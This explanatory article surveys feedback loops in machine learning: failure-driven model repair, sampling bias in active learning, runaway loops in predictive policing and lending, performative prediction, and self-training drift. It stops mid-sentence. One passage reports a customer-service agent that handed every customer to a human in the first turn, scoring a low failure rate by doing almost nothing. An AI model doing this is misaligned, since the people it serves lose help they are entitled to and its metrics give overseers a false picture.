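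The repaired model seems to have learned some of this rule too. It corrected 88.9% of held-out negation failures, but its accuracy on negation in the independently labelled pairs fell from 88.7% to 79.7%. Accuracy rose slightly for negations about present objects but fell from 88.0% to 65.9% for those about absent objects. Only 6.1% of the negations in its training data were about absent objects.

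The results on position questions show that some of the repair is genuine. On the independently labelled position pairs whose wording suggested the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 97.5%, which the model couldn't have achieved without using the photograph.

### How much the search for failures added

The last row of the table weakens the case for failure mining. In that experiment, the researchers replaced the failures with randomly drawn pairs that the same judges had verified. They trained this version only once. Its repair rate was about nine points lower, but its accuracy on the independently labelled pairs was 92.0%, compared with 92.8% in the matching run with failures, which is well within the margin of error.

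Random pairs also needed less checking. The judges approved 72.5% of them, so each usable pair required checking about 1.4 candidates, compared with 3.0 for failures. The original model had failed on 22.9% of the random pairs used for training, so a random sample contained many of its mistakes. Searching should help more when failures are rare, as selection did for rare text categories.

### Damage to tasks that nobody was trying to change

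In another test, the model sees two images that differ in one spatial relation and chooses the one that matches a caption. It then does the same for the opposite caption and must get both right. The original model succeeded 74.3% of the time and the repaired model 49.6%. The original typically took about 131 tokens to describe both images and choose one. The repaired model usually answered with a single word and often picked the same image for both captions.

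Training on the replay examples alone lowered the score to 48.4%, so the data meant to prevent forgetting was enough to cause this damage. None of those examples required comparing two images. When Qi and Wang replaced some of them with 750 pairs of two-image questions, one training run recovered completely, but the average over five runs was only 62.0%. Asking the repaired model to describe both images first recovered 10.7 points on average, so the model still had part of the ability but had stopped using it.

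The repair also depended on how the program phrased its questions. Rewording the held-out failures about position lowered the repair rate on them from 92.9% to 76.8%. A separate test used photographs of one object under another, with one yes/no question asking whether the first object was under the second and another asking whether it was on the second. The original model answered both questions correctly 84.5% of the time, and the repaired model only 26.4%. The repaired model correctly said that the first object was under the second, but often said that it was on the second as well. When it chose among four captions for the same photographs, it got every one right.

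### The test sets a loop needs

Each of these problems shows up in one kind of test and is easy to miss in the others.

| Test set | Problem it can reveal | Result for the repaired vision model |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out failures, with a baseline that sees only the question | The targeted errors remain, or a shortcut explains the repair | 82.8%, against 73.2% from wording alone |
| A random sample of inputs with independent labels | The model is no better overall | Accuracy rose from 87.4% to 92.4% |
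| Enough cases of each kind, including kinds that are rare among the failures | An average hides a large loss | Negations about absent objects fell from 88.0% to 65.9% |
| Tasks that the training data leaves out | Forgetting | Two-image accuracy fell from 74.3% to 49.6% |
| Reworded questions and inputs from a new source | The repair works only on the generator's own examples | Accuracy on "under" photographs fell from 84.5% to 26.4% |

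For a deployed model, the random sample should come from real use. Qi and Wang's sample came from their question generator, so the 92.4% doesn't measure how well the model would do on questions that people ask.

A team also needs test data that it doesn't use to make decisions. If it tries twenty training recipes and keeps the one with the highest score, some of that score is luck. Qi and Wang set aside 1,500 failures until they had settled on their method, and the repair rate on these was 82.9%. They also named four outside benchmarks in advance. The model gained 2.9 points on one part of these benchmarks, lost 3.3 on another, and showed no clear change on the rest.

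The choice of measure also affects the result. The researchers had written down a rule beforehand for choosing a recipe based on the repair rate. Under this rule, the winning recipe was one that used bare yes/no answers, but they overrode the rule because that recipe also made the model say yes too often.

### Confirming that a production failure is the model's own

Qi and Wang could check every label against a photograph. But when a deployed system fails, the cause may be a badly written instruction or a broken tool, and retraining the model to compensate could make things worse.

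In one case study of Pioneer Agent, which Atreja and colleagues built at Fastino Labs, a small model sorted 2,999 requests into 30 categories and got 453 wrong. The agent found that questions about flight status and replacement cards both often began with "how long", and that the model usually treated them as questions about the time. The agent tests such a pattern with new inputs chosen to fit the suspected cause. If the model seems to confuse two categories, the agent writes requests close to the boundary between them. If the model seems to fail on long inputs, the agent takes short ones that the model got right and lengthens them until the model fails.

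Checking a failure on new inputs can show whether it is systematic, but not whether the label is right. If a judge consistently applies a category wrongly, it will mislabel the new inputs in the same way, and they will appear to confirm the failure.

CARE, the customer-service loop at the food-delivery company Keeta, puts more effort into checking whether a suspected failure is real. Jiang and colleagues have an outside frontier model inspect conversations in stages. A screening stage ranks suspicious conversations, and an analysis stage must tie each conclusion to evidence in the log. An independent reviewer then challenges the analysis. No stage has access to the version of the model that handled the conversation or to anyone else's scores for it. If the reviewer can't confirm a failure, the system records the case as inconclusive and doesn't train on it.

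For each confirmed failure, the system then looks for the component responsible. Where possible, it replays the conversation while changing the model, the written policy or the tools one at a time. In one failure, a customer asked about an order from one restaurant, and the agent kept reporting on an older order from another. The tool that identifies the current order had also returned the older one, so the conversation alone doesn't show whether the model or the tool needs fixing. If the evidence doesn't identify a cause, the system labels the cause unknown.

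### Building the training set and choosing where to start

Pioneer Agent builds its training set from corrected failures and hard negatives, which are similar inputs with a different right answer. If developers have already fine-tuned the model, the agent also includes 10–20% of the earlier training data. The set for the request classifier had 1,254 examples.

The agent then trains from the original base model every time, even when a fine-tuned version is in use. The new model's behaviour therefore depends on one known dataset, and the agent can undo a change by going back to the previous dataset. This is practical because models this small take 2 to 30 minutes to train.

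CARE instead continues from the version currently in use and keeps the previous one as a fallback. It builds each training example from a single decision by cutting a failed conversation at the first wrong one, because everything later depends on that mistake. An outside model then writes the smallest correction that would fix it, and a separate verifier checks the result. The correction may use only what the agent could have known at that moment. Suppose a tool reported that an order was "not picked up" and the agent told the customer that the food was still being prepared. The correction can remove the unsupported claim, but it can't insert an order status that appeared later.

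The model doesn't copy these corrections directly. It writes its own reply at the point of failure, and a frozen copy of the same model, which also sees the diagnosis and the correction, serves as its teacher. For each token of the reply, training reduces the difference between the two models' probabilities:

$$\sum_{v} q(v)\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

Here $q(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$ and $p(v)$ is the probability from the model in training. The sum covers the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, and the system sets any negative total to zero. If the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the loss is 0.83. Where the diagnosis makes no difference, the teacher and the model start with the same probabilities, so the loss starts at zero and does little to change the model. Like Qi and Wang's replay, this keeps the model close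 to its earlier behaviour.

Jiang and colleagues compared this teacher-based method with two simpler ones, using the same 280 corrections for all three. After ordinary fine-tuning on the corrections, the model called tools continuously. Direct preference optimization, which trained it to prefer each correction over the original mistake, produced a model that handed customers to a human in the first turn. That model passed 15.1% of simulated cases, compared with 94.1% for the teacher-based method. Neither simpler method included replay, which might have prevented these failures.

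### Deciding on release, and the results

Pioneer Agent requires a target score on the known failures and allows at most two new errors. It also applies that limit to the previous round's tests, so that a new repair doesn't undo an older one. In the case study, the retrained classifier got 450 of the 453 failures and 197 of the 198 previously correct cases right. One of the three remaining failures had a wrong label. When the agent added 17 examples to fix the other two, the score on the failures fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, so the agent went back to the earlier version.

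Atreja and colleagues summarise the result as an improvement from 84.9% to 99.3%, but these figures aren't comparable because the first is the pass rate on all 2,999 requests and the second covers only the 453 failures. The model was trained on corrected versions of those failures, so the 99.3% doesn't measure how well it would do on new requests. The score also can't be used to detect wrong corrections, because learning them would raise it too.

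The limit of two new errors works well for catching widespread damage. A model that had broken 5% of the previously correct answers would have less than a 1% chance of passing a check of 198 cases. But a kind of request that made up 1% of that sample would appear only twice, and the model could get both wrong and still pass.

Fastino Labs also tested the agent on its own benchmark, using artificial logs in which up to 40% of the examples were harmful to train on. In all seven scenarios, the agent kept or improved the model's score, while retraining on everything ended 16.5 to 43 points behind. Retraining on everything is a weak baseline, because it included the model's own wrong answers and many wrong corrections. In a fairer test on 572 maths problems, with correct labels for every method, the agent's training set gave 72.2% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for clean benchmark data with no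 production failures. The gap is about six problems, too small to show that learning from failures helped. As in the vision study, most of the benefit seems to come from keeping bad examples out.

CARE bases its release decision on two measures from a fixed set of 559 simulated conversations. One is the pass rate, $A$. A conversation passes only if the agent took the required steps, did nothing forbidden, and left the simulated order records in the right state. Claiming to have issued a refund doesn't count. The other is the failure rate, $R$, which AI inspectors determine by reading the same conversations. With both in percent, the combined score is

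$$S=\frac{A+(100-R)}{2}$$

A candidate must score at least as high as the current version, then do well enough in a live comparison with the commercial model it is meant to replace, before a person approves it.

Combining the measures matters because a model can avoid failures by doing very little. The version that handed every customer to a human had a failure rate of only 1.88%, but its combined score was 56.6. However, because the combined score is an average, it can rise even when one measure gets worse. In the fifth round, the pass rate fell from 95.2% to 94.1%, but the failure rate improved from 4.11% to 1.97%. The combined score rose from 95.5 to 96.1, so the new version qualified.

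Over all five rounds, the number of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from about 36 to 11. The developers ran this evaluation themselves, and they haven't yet compared the AI inspectors' verdicts with those of human annotators in each language. The final version's small lead over the commercial model in customer ratings isn't statistically significant, so the ratings support only a claim of parity. Engineers also changed the surrounding software between rounds, which may explain part of the drop in failures. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often the system traces a failure to the right component, so some of the 280 corrections may have trained the model to compensate for faults elsewhere.

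## When the system learns only from the places it looks

A selection rule decides which examples in the pool get labelled, and the labelled set looks less like the data distribution with every round. Researchers call this sampling bias. If the rule never selects examples from some part of the data, the model can stay wrong about that part indefinitely. Checking labels for mistakes doesn't fix this, because none of the labels come from that part.

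### Five per cent error, however many labels

Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives a small example in which points lie on a line in four groups. The classifier is a single cut-off that labels everything to its left negative and everything to its right positive.

| Group, from left to right | Share of the data | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | All negative |
| Second | 5% | All positive |
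| Third | 5% | Left half negative, right half positive |
| Fourth | 45% | All positive |

The best cut-off lies between the first and second groups and misclassifies only the negative half of the third group, for an error of 2.5%.

Suppose the learner starts with the labels of ten random points and afterwards always requests the label of the point nearest its current cut-off. There is a 35% chance that all ten points come from the two large groups. If they do, the first cut-off falls roughly midway between those groups, inside the third group, and every point it requests from then on is also in the third group. The learner settles on the place in that group where the labels change. It gets the whole second group wrong, for an error of 5%, and more labels wouldn't help because none would come from the second group.

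A larger random start makes this less likely. With 60 random labels, the chance of missing the second group is under 5%. But Dasgupta expects the problem to be worse in data with many dimensions, where a small group could lie in many more places. Another solution is selective sampling, in which the learner requests labels wherever plausible classifiers disagree. After the first ten labels, every cut-off between the two large groups is still plausible, so the learner can't overlook the second group. This method isn't practical for large neural networks, though.

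### Weighting each label by the chance of asking for it

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, let the learner concentrate on some examples without forgetting the rest. When an example arrives, the learner sets a probability $p$ and requests the label with that probability. If it gets the label, the example counts $1/p$ times in training. To estimate a classifier's loss after $T$ examples, the learner adds up the weighted losses over the set $R$ of examples whose labels it requested:

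$$\text{estimated loss}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i\in R}\frac{\text{loss on example } i}{p_i}$$

If the system has a one-in-ten chance of requesting a label for an example, it counts that example ten times when it makes the request and not at all otherwise, so on average the example counts once.

Suppose 1,000 points arrive in exactly the proportions above. The learner asks about every point in the third group and one in ten elsewhere.

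| Group | Points | Labels | Weight of each label | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and fourth | 900 | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| Second | 50 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Third | 50 | 50 | 1 | 50 |

The cut-off inside the third group gets 5 of these 145 labels wrong, and the best cut-off gets 25 wrong. If every label counted equally, the learner would choose the worse cut-off, despite having labels from every group. The weights raise the first error total to 50 and leave the second at 25, so the learner chooses the better cut-off.

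The weights also make the result depend more on luck. If the learner requests only two labels from the second group, their total weight is 20 and the learner chooses the worse cut-off. Something like this happens about 11% of the time with 1,000 points and almost never with 10,000.

Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that the learner eventually finds the best classifier in its family as long as $p$ never falls below some fixed minimum, $p_{\min}$. Their proof limits the number of labels it needs to at most $2/p_{\min}^2$ times as many as ordinary training, which is 200 times for a minimum of 0.1. In their experiments, a version that sets $p$ according to how much the remaining plausible classifiers disagree needed substantially fewer labels than random selection.

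### LURE, and when the correction hurts

Inverse weights work for a stream. In a pool, the program never picks the same example twice, so the probabilities change after every pick and plain inverse weights give a biased estimate. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derived weights that allow for this. Their levelled unbiased risk estimator, LURE, estimates a model's average loss over a pool of $N$ examples from $M$ labels:

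$$\text{LURE}=\frac{v_1\ell_1+v_2\ell_2+\dots+v_M\ell_M}{M},\qquad v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{k_m-1}\left(\frac{1}{k_m\,q_m}-1\right)$$

Here $\ell_m$ is the loss on the example picked at step $m$, $k_m=N-m+1$ is the number of examples left to pick from, and $q_m$ is the program's probability of picking that example. Under random selection $q_m$ is $1/k_m$, so every weight is 1 and LURE is the ordinary average. With a pool of 1,000 and 100 labels, a first pick ten times as likely as under random selection gets a weight of 0.19, and one half as likely gets 1.90. The weights average 1 at every step, so early picks don't count more than late ones, which is what "levelled" refers to.

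LURE works only if every remaining example has some chance of being selected. A rule that always picks the highest-scoring example gives all the others a probability of zero, and no weighting can correct for examples that could never be selected. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking an example at random with a small probability and following the rule the rest of the time.

The weights worked as intended for evaluating a trained model. Without them, the chosen labels made the model look worse than it was, because the rule had picked hard examples. The weights also improved the training of a straight-line model, where a few unusual points can tilt the whole line.

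But when Farquhar and colleagues trained small neural networks on images of digits and clothing, the corrected versions did no better and often slightly worse. They attribute this to two biases that partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, which makes its training loss too low, while choosing hard examples pushes the loss up. The correction removes only the second bias, so nothing offsets the first. Their main network had only about 80,000 parameters, so it is unclear how far this applies to much larger models.

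Researchers now use the same idea to test models with fewer labels, and they call this active testing. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) applies LURE to language models, and *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) compares a newer method with versions of LURE. Random sampling also gives the right estimate on average, so LURE helps only if its estimates vary less. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) describes the ideal case, in which the program picks examples in proportion to the model's loss on them. Nobody knows those losses before labelling, and a poor guess can make the estimate less reliable than one from random sampling.

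Lewis and Gale left open in 1994 how to evaluate a classifier using labels that it helped choose. LURE partly solves this problem. It uses weights to correct for how the examples were chosen, but the classifier must not have been trained on the same labels.

### Patrols that confirm their own records

A learner choosing from a pool can go back to examples it neglected, but many deployed systems can't, because they observe an outcome only if they act.

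Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied this in software that uses records of past incidents to decide where police should patrol. They modelled two neighbourhoods, A and B, and one officer:

1. An urn holds one ball for each recorded incident, red for A and black for B.
2. Each day, someone draws a ball at random, and the officer goes to the matching neighbourhood.
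3. The officer discovers an incident with a probability equal to that neighbourhood's true crime rate.
4. The drawn ball goes back. If the officer discovered an incident, another ball of the same colour goes in too.

Suppose the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B, though the crime rate is 10% in both. Over 1,000 days, the officer spends about 600 days in A and discovers 60 incidents, and spends 400 days in B and discovers 40. The urn now holds 120 balls for A and 80 for B. A has 60% of the new incidents because the officer spent 60% of the days there, not because it has more crime. A's share of the balls moves around by chance early on and eventually settles at a value unrelated to the crime rates.

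If the rates differ, the share doesn't settle at the right value either. Suppose the rate is 10% in A and 20% in B, and the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour. Ignoring chance, it develops like this:

| Days | Balls for A | Balls for B | Patrols sent to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1,250 | 100 | 200 | 67% |
| 5,250 | 200 | 800 | 80% |
| 29,250 | 500 | 5,000 | 91% |

The paper's goal is to patrol in proportion to crime, so B should get 67% of patrols because it has two-thirds of the crime. In the urn model, B's share keeps rising past 67% because more patrols in B produce more records from B.

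Ensign and colleagues proved that the neighbourhood with more crime eventually gets every patrol, even if the rates are 10% and 11%. With those rates and the same starting urn, though, B's share would take about 1.4 million days to reach even two-thirds. The loop runs faster when the system forgets old records. In a simulation based on estimated drug use in Oakland, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Over 1,000 days, the patrols converged on the busier of two areas, which should have had 56.7% of them.

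Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can call the police from a neighbourhood that has no patrol. If reports and discoveries count equally and both match the true crime rates, B's share in the example above settles at 73% instead of 100%. For the two Oakland areas, the same formula gives about 60%, which is fairly close to the correct share of 56.7%. These figures assume that residents report crime equally well everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues point to considerable evidence that they don't.

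They correct this by discarding some of the discovered incidents. If 60% of patrols go to A, the system discards 60% of the incidents that officers discover there and 40% of those from B. In the example with equal crime rates, 24 of the 60 incidents from A remain and 24 of the 40 from B, so the new records correctly show no difference. This corrects the same bias as weighting by inverse probability, but it wastes data.

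They also simulated the correction with PredPol, a commercial system, without changing the software. The predictions were still noisy, but they fluctuated around the right shares. The correction can't help if a neighbourhood never gets a patrol. It also doesn't fix errors in how officers record crime. If officers discover twice as many incidents in A for the same amount of crime, the corrected system will estimate that A has twice as much crime.

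### Loans that nobody made

A lender learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them. This is called the selective labels problem. It also affects résumé screening, the subject of *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), because a company sees how an interview goes only for the applicants it invites. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further cases in medical testing, child welfare and content moderation.

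*Hidden Tails* (2026) reports that the online lender LendingClub rejected 337,277 applications from 2012. Another 53,367 became loans with a known outcome, and 8,644 of those (16%) ended in default. Based on these outcomes alone, the default rate if LendingClub had accepted everyone could have been anywhere from 2%, if every rejected applicant had repaid, to 89%, if none had.

If a lender's model underestimates the risk of lending to some group, defaults will show up in the next round of data. But if the model overestimates the risk, the lender won't see the mistake, because it rejects the people who would have repaid.

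*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses an example to prove how badly retraining can go. Every applicant in the example would repay a loan. The model is simple and can raise one group's score only by lowering the other's. The lender accepts only the group with the higher score, which is 10% of applicants. Those applicants all repay, so retraining raises their group's score as far as possible and lowers the other group's as far as possible. With labels for everyone, the best model of this kind would give both groups the same score.

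Testing on accepted applicants also hides the problem. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) simulated a lender that repeatedly retrained its model on the people it had accepted. A test on past accepted customers, whom earlier versions of the model had already screened, suggested that about 1.4% of the people the model approved would default. Among new applicants, about 21% of those it approved defaulted.

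They also had data from Monedo, a lender that had approved some loans at random, which let them test models on a fair sample of applicants. When a model was trained only on accepted customers, 23.9% of the applicants it approved defaulted. Their best method for guessing whether rejected applicants would have defaulted reduced this to 22.1%. Labelling every rejected applicant as a defaulter raised it to 31.4%. Guessing the missing outcomes helped more with evaluation, where it reduced the typical error in the predicted default rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3.

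### A stable model and a good one

The system's decisions can change outcomes as well as determine which ones it sees. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

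Let $D(\theta)$ be the data distribution that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. A stable model has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate is judged on the data that it would produce itself:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta)\qquad\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

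Retraining a stable model changes nothing, so a team that sees its model stop changing might conclude that it has found the best one.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which also works as a story about loans. Half of the applicants have a steady income, $x=1$, and the other half don't, $x=-1$. The model predicts a repayment probability of $\frac12+\theta x$, and the true probability is $\frac12+\mu x+\varepsilon\theta x$. Here $\mu$ is the difference that income makes by itself, and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the prediction's own effect, for example through interest rates. With squared error as the loss,

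$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon}\qquad\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}}=\frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With $\mu=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, if the bank starts by treating everyone alike ($\theta=0$), 70% of people with a steady income repay and 30% of the others do. Repeated retraining moves $\theta$ to 0.2, then 0.25, then 0.2625, approaching 0.267.

| Model | Predicted repayment: steady income, others | Actual repayment: steady income, others | Squared error |
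|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 76.7%, 23.3% | 76.7%, 23.3% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 90%, 10% | 80%, 20% | 0.170 |

The stable model's predictions are exactly right on average, partly because they helped cause the outcomes they predicted. The optimal model's predictions are too extreme, but its error is lower because it makes people more predictable by causing more of those without a steady income to default. "Optimal" therefore means only that the model minimises the loss someone chose. Neither model is good for those applicants, who would repay more often if the bank treated everyone alike.

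Retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and people's behaviour doesn't respond too strongly to changes in the model. Otherwise it may never converge. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the stable model is close to the optimal one under certain assumptions, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two can also be far apart.

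### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

Most of the evidence above comes from proofs and simulations. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. For a week in 2022, the platform promoted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. For a random tenth of users, it raised the score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the person's feed. A typical user gets about 400 recommendations a day.

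Users with the boost spent 14.75% more time on the app at night that week than the control group, and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks after the campaign, they were still using the app 3.6% more at night. A shorter study would have missed this later increase. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that field studies often have short observation periods.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content. Those users rarely saw it, so they produced little data about whether they liked it, and the recommender didn't learn to show them more. The campaign supplied the missing data. In the following eight weeks, recommendations also shifted toward games and anime and away from videos about books and cars.

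Random assignment makes it likely that the boost caused the extra use, but this explanation is less certain. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 0.6% in those eight weeks, while games' share rose by 3.9%. Users also became more likely to watch what they were shown in almost every category. Only about 16% of the users with the boost saw a reminder because of it, so a single short video would have to have raised their night use by 93%, which is surprisingly large.

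If the explanation is right, a small amount of exploration corrected a blind spot in the recommender. It also defeated the purpose of the campaign, which was to get people to go to bed, because the recommender learned what kept them watching.

### What a random share costs

The usual remedy in all these cases is to choose some observations at random. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has done this for years. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the IRS audits about 15,000 randomly selected tax returns a year, almost line by line, in addition to its audits of suspicious returns. It uses the random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train a model that scores returns for risk. Results from the targeted audits aren't used to train that model, so its own scores don't influence which returns it learns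 from.

Henderson and colleagues used past random audits to simulate other ways of choosing 600 returns a year. The table shows the tax recovered over the whole simulation and how well each method estimated the average underpayment. Bias is how far off the estimates were on average, and spread is their standard deviation, both as a percentage of the true figure.

| Choice of returns | Tax recovered | Bias | Spread | Audits that found under $200 |
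|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| One-tenth random, with a model's estimate | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| One-tenth random, estimate from that tenth only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

Purely targeted audits recovered the most money, so this feedback loop didn't run away as the urn does. The two years of random audits at the start of the simulation, along with large year-to-year variation in the returns, may have provided enough exploration. But the targeted method's estimate of unpaid tax had a large bias. Making a tenth of the audits random cut that bias by more than half and lowered revenue by about 5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

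Adaptive bin sampling gives riskier returns a higher chance of an audit and weights each result by the inverse of that chance. This removes nearly all the bias, but a single estimate can easily be off by a third. The model's estimate would usually be closer when a tenth of the audits are random. But nobody can tell from the data how biased the model's estimate is, which Henderson and colleagues consider unacceptable for many public agencies.

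A random sample is good at revealing large blind spots. Sixty random observations have a 95% chance of including at least one from a group that makes up 5% of the data, such as the second group in Dasgupta's example. For a group that makes up 0.1% of the data, the same chance requires about 3,000 observations, and one observation from a group is rarely enough to reveal a pattern. Random audits also miss income that auditors don't know how to detect.

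It can be hard to measure whether the benefits of exploration outweigh its drawbacks. If a platform shows unfamiliar videos to 5% of its users and some become popular, the recommender will soon show them to everyone else, so comparing the two groups of users misses the benefit. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes an experiment that divides both the users and the videos, so that 5% of users explore their own 5% of the videos.

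Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, shows for a simplified setting that if future outcomes matter as much as present ones, the best policy always keeps some chance of accepting. But he takes the decision-maker's point of view, and the policy may harm other people. Suppose a lender approves 400 random applicants whom it would normally reject. If 40% default at a loss of $1,000 each and the rest bring in $150 each, the lender loses $124,000 and learns the group's default rate to within about five percentage points, but 160 people now have a default on their records. In the IRS simulation, more than half of the random audits found almost nothing, so they mostly burdened people who had paid what they owed.

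Random exploration is hardest to justify when a bad outcome is severe or irreversible. A court shouldn't release a defendant it considers dangerous just to find out whether the prediction was right. One compromise is to explore only among people just below the acceptance threshold, where the expected harm is smallest, but this reveals little about people far below it.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method that needs no random acceptances. For each rejected applicant, the lender sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability of repayment and trains the model against the worst case within those limits. In their lending simulations, the method did almost as well as having every label. It requires some information about rejected applicants from another source, because without it the limits are 0 and 1.

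A hospital could reasonably offer an extra blood test to a random sample of patients whom its model classifies as healthy. It couldn't justify giving them all a biopsy, so it would have to wait and see which of them later became ill.

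## When the model supplies its own answers

Getting the right answer from someone else is usually the expensive part of the loop, so researchers have long tried to do without it. In self-training, the model labels new examples itself, adds the ones it labeled most confidently to the training set, and retrains.

Keeping only the model's confident answers often works, because they tend to be right more often than doubtful ones. Suppose the wildlife model labels 1,000 new photographs and gets 800 right. If it gives a probability of at least 0.9 to 700 of the right answers and 35 of the wrong ones, keeping only those 735 cuts the share of wrong labels from 20% to under 5%. The 35 wrong labels that remain cause the problems.

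### How a confident error spreads

Suppose the labelled set contains ten photographs of stocky animals with dark faces, nine of them badgers and one a raccoon dog. For simplicity, assume that the probability the model gives each label for a similar photograph equals that label's share of the group. Each round brings ten new photographs, all of raccoon dogs, and the model keeps any label it assigns a probability of at least 0.90.

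| | Badger labels | Raccoon dog labels | Probability of badger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 1 | 0.900 |
| After one round | 19 | 1 | 0.950 |
| After two rounds | 29 | 1 | 0.967 |
| After three rounds | 39 | 1 | 0.975 |

The model becomes more certain each round, although it has learned nothing new about badgers. A threshold of 0.95 would have stopped this at the start, because the model would have kept none of the ten labels. Raising it to 0.95 after the first round is too late, because filtering stops an error only if the model's confidence in it is below the threshold.

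Early correction also has more effect. If the biologist labels the first ten photographs herself, the probability of badger falls to 0.45. After three bad rounds, ten correct labels lower it only to 0.78. The model's own output is enough to reinforce its errors, whereas the patrol records in the police example reinforced themselves through what officers saw.

### A program that taught itself to read the web

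Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran a loop like this for years. Their Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) started in January 2010 and read web pages around the clock to collect facts and get better at reading. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge et al., 2010) describes its first 67 days. NELL began with 123 categories, such as cities and baked goods, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays for which team, with 10 to 15 examples of each.

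Four of NELL's components proposed new facts. One learned phrases such as "mayor of X" from known cities, then searched for other names that appeared in the same phrases. Another found lists and tables containing known examples and took the remaining entries. A third classified names by their form, such as whether they ended in "college", and the fourth inferred facts from other facts. NELL accepted a fact if one component gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several proposed it with less confidence. Accepted facts served as training data for the components, and this early version never removed them.

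Human judges checked 100 facts from each third of the run. They found 90% correct in the first third, 71% in the second, and 57% in the last. Some decline was inevitable because the easiest facts come first, but NELL was also training on its own errors. It had accepted "cookies" as a baked good, then learned from web pages about browsers that baked goods appear in the phrase "X are enabled in". It used that phrase to find "persistent cookies". The component that classifies phrases by their form could have blocked the error, but it had learned that phrases ending in "cookies" are baked goods, so it accepted this one too.

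If two components each accept 10% of wrong candidates and their errors are independent, only 1% of wrong candidates pass both. When the errors have a common cause, as they did here, up to 10% can pass both.

The drift varied widely between categories. All 75 record labels that the judges sampled were correct. For card games, accuracy fell from 40% to 20% to zero, while NELL added more than twice as many "card games" in the last third as in the first two combined. Casino spam had filled the category with phrases such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list". A category that is growing quickly may therefore be accumulating errors.

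People did little during this run except spend a few minutes after every ten rounds approving or rejecting inference rules. Carlson and colleagues planned to add 10 to 15 minutes of human help a day. They suggested that NELL could use active learning to ask about a phrase like "X are enabled in", since one answer could block many false facts.

Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues (2015) report in *Never-Ending Learning* that by November 2014 NELL held about 89 million beliefs, 2 million of them with high confidence. People had marked 85,088 beliefs as wrong, an average of 2.4 corrections a month for each category or relation. To measure progress, the researchers took NELL's knowledge from ten points in its history, ran each version on the same web text, and checked the new facts it extracted with the highest confidence.

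Accuracy was fairly high at round 166, just after a burst in which people supplied 31% of all the corrections NELL received. It was lower from round 261 to round 731, then reached 85% by the end. The corrections probably caused the early peak, but the researchers had no uncorrected version of NELL for comparison, and they also added new kinds of learning over the years. Some errors survived, such as "cloud layer" being accepted as a position in a sports team because NELL had learned to classify phrases ending in "layer" that way.

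Mitchell and colleagues point out that a system like this can detect only whether its beliefs agree with one another, so it can become more consistent without becoming more correct.

### Exercises near the limit of a model's ability

NELL read text that people had written, but some language models now train on exercises that they or other models write. These exercises are meant to be neither too easy nor too hard. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem.

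In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to write programming exercises and to solve them. The model writes a short program and an input, and the Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. Each exercise hides one of the three, so the model has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program from examples.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without the interpreter. They made two copies of a model. The Challenger writes maths questions and the Solver answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer becomes the label. The two systems reward the writing of an exercise differently:

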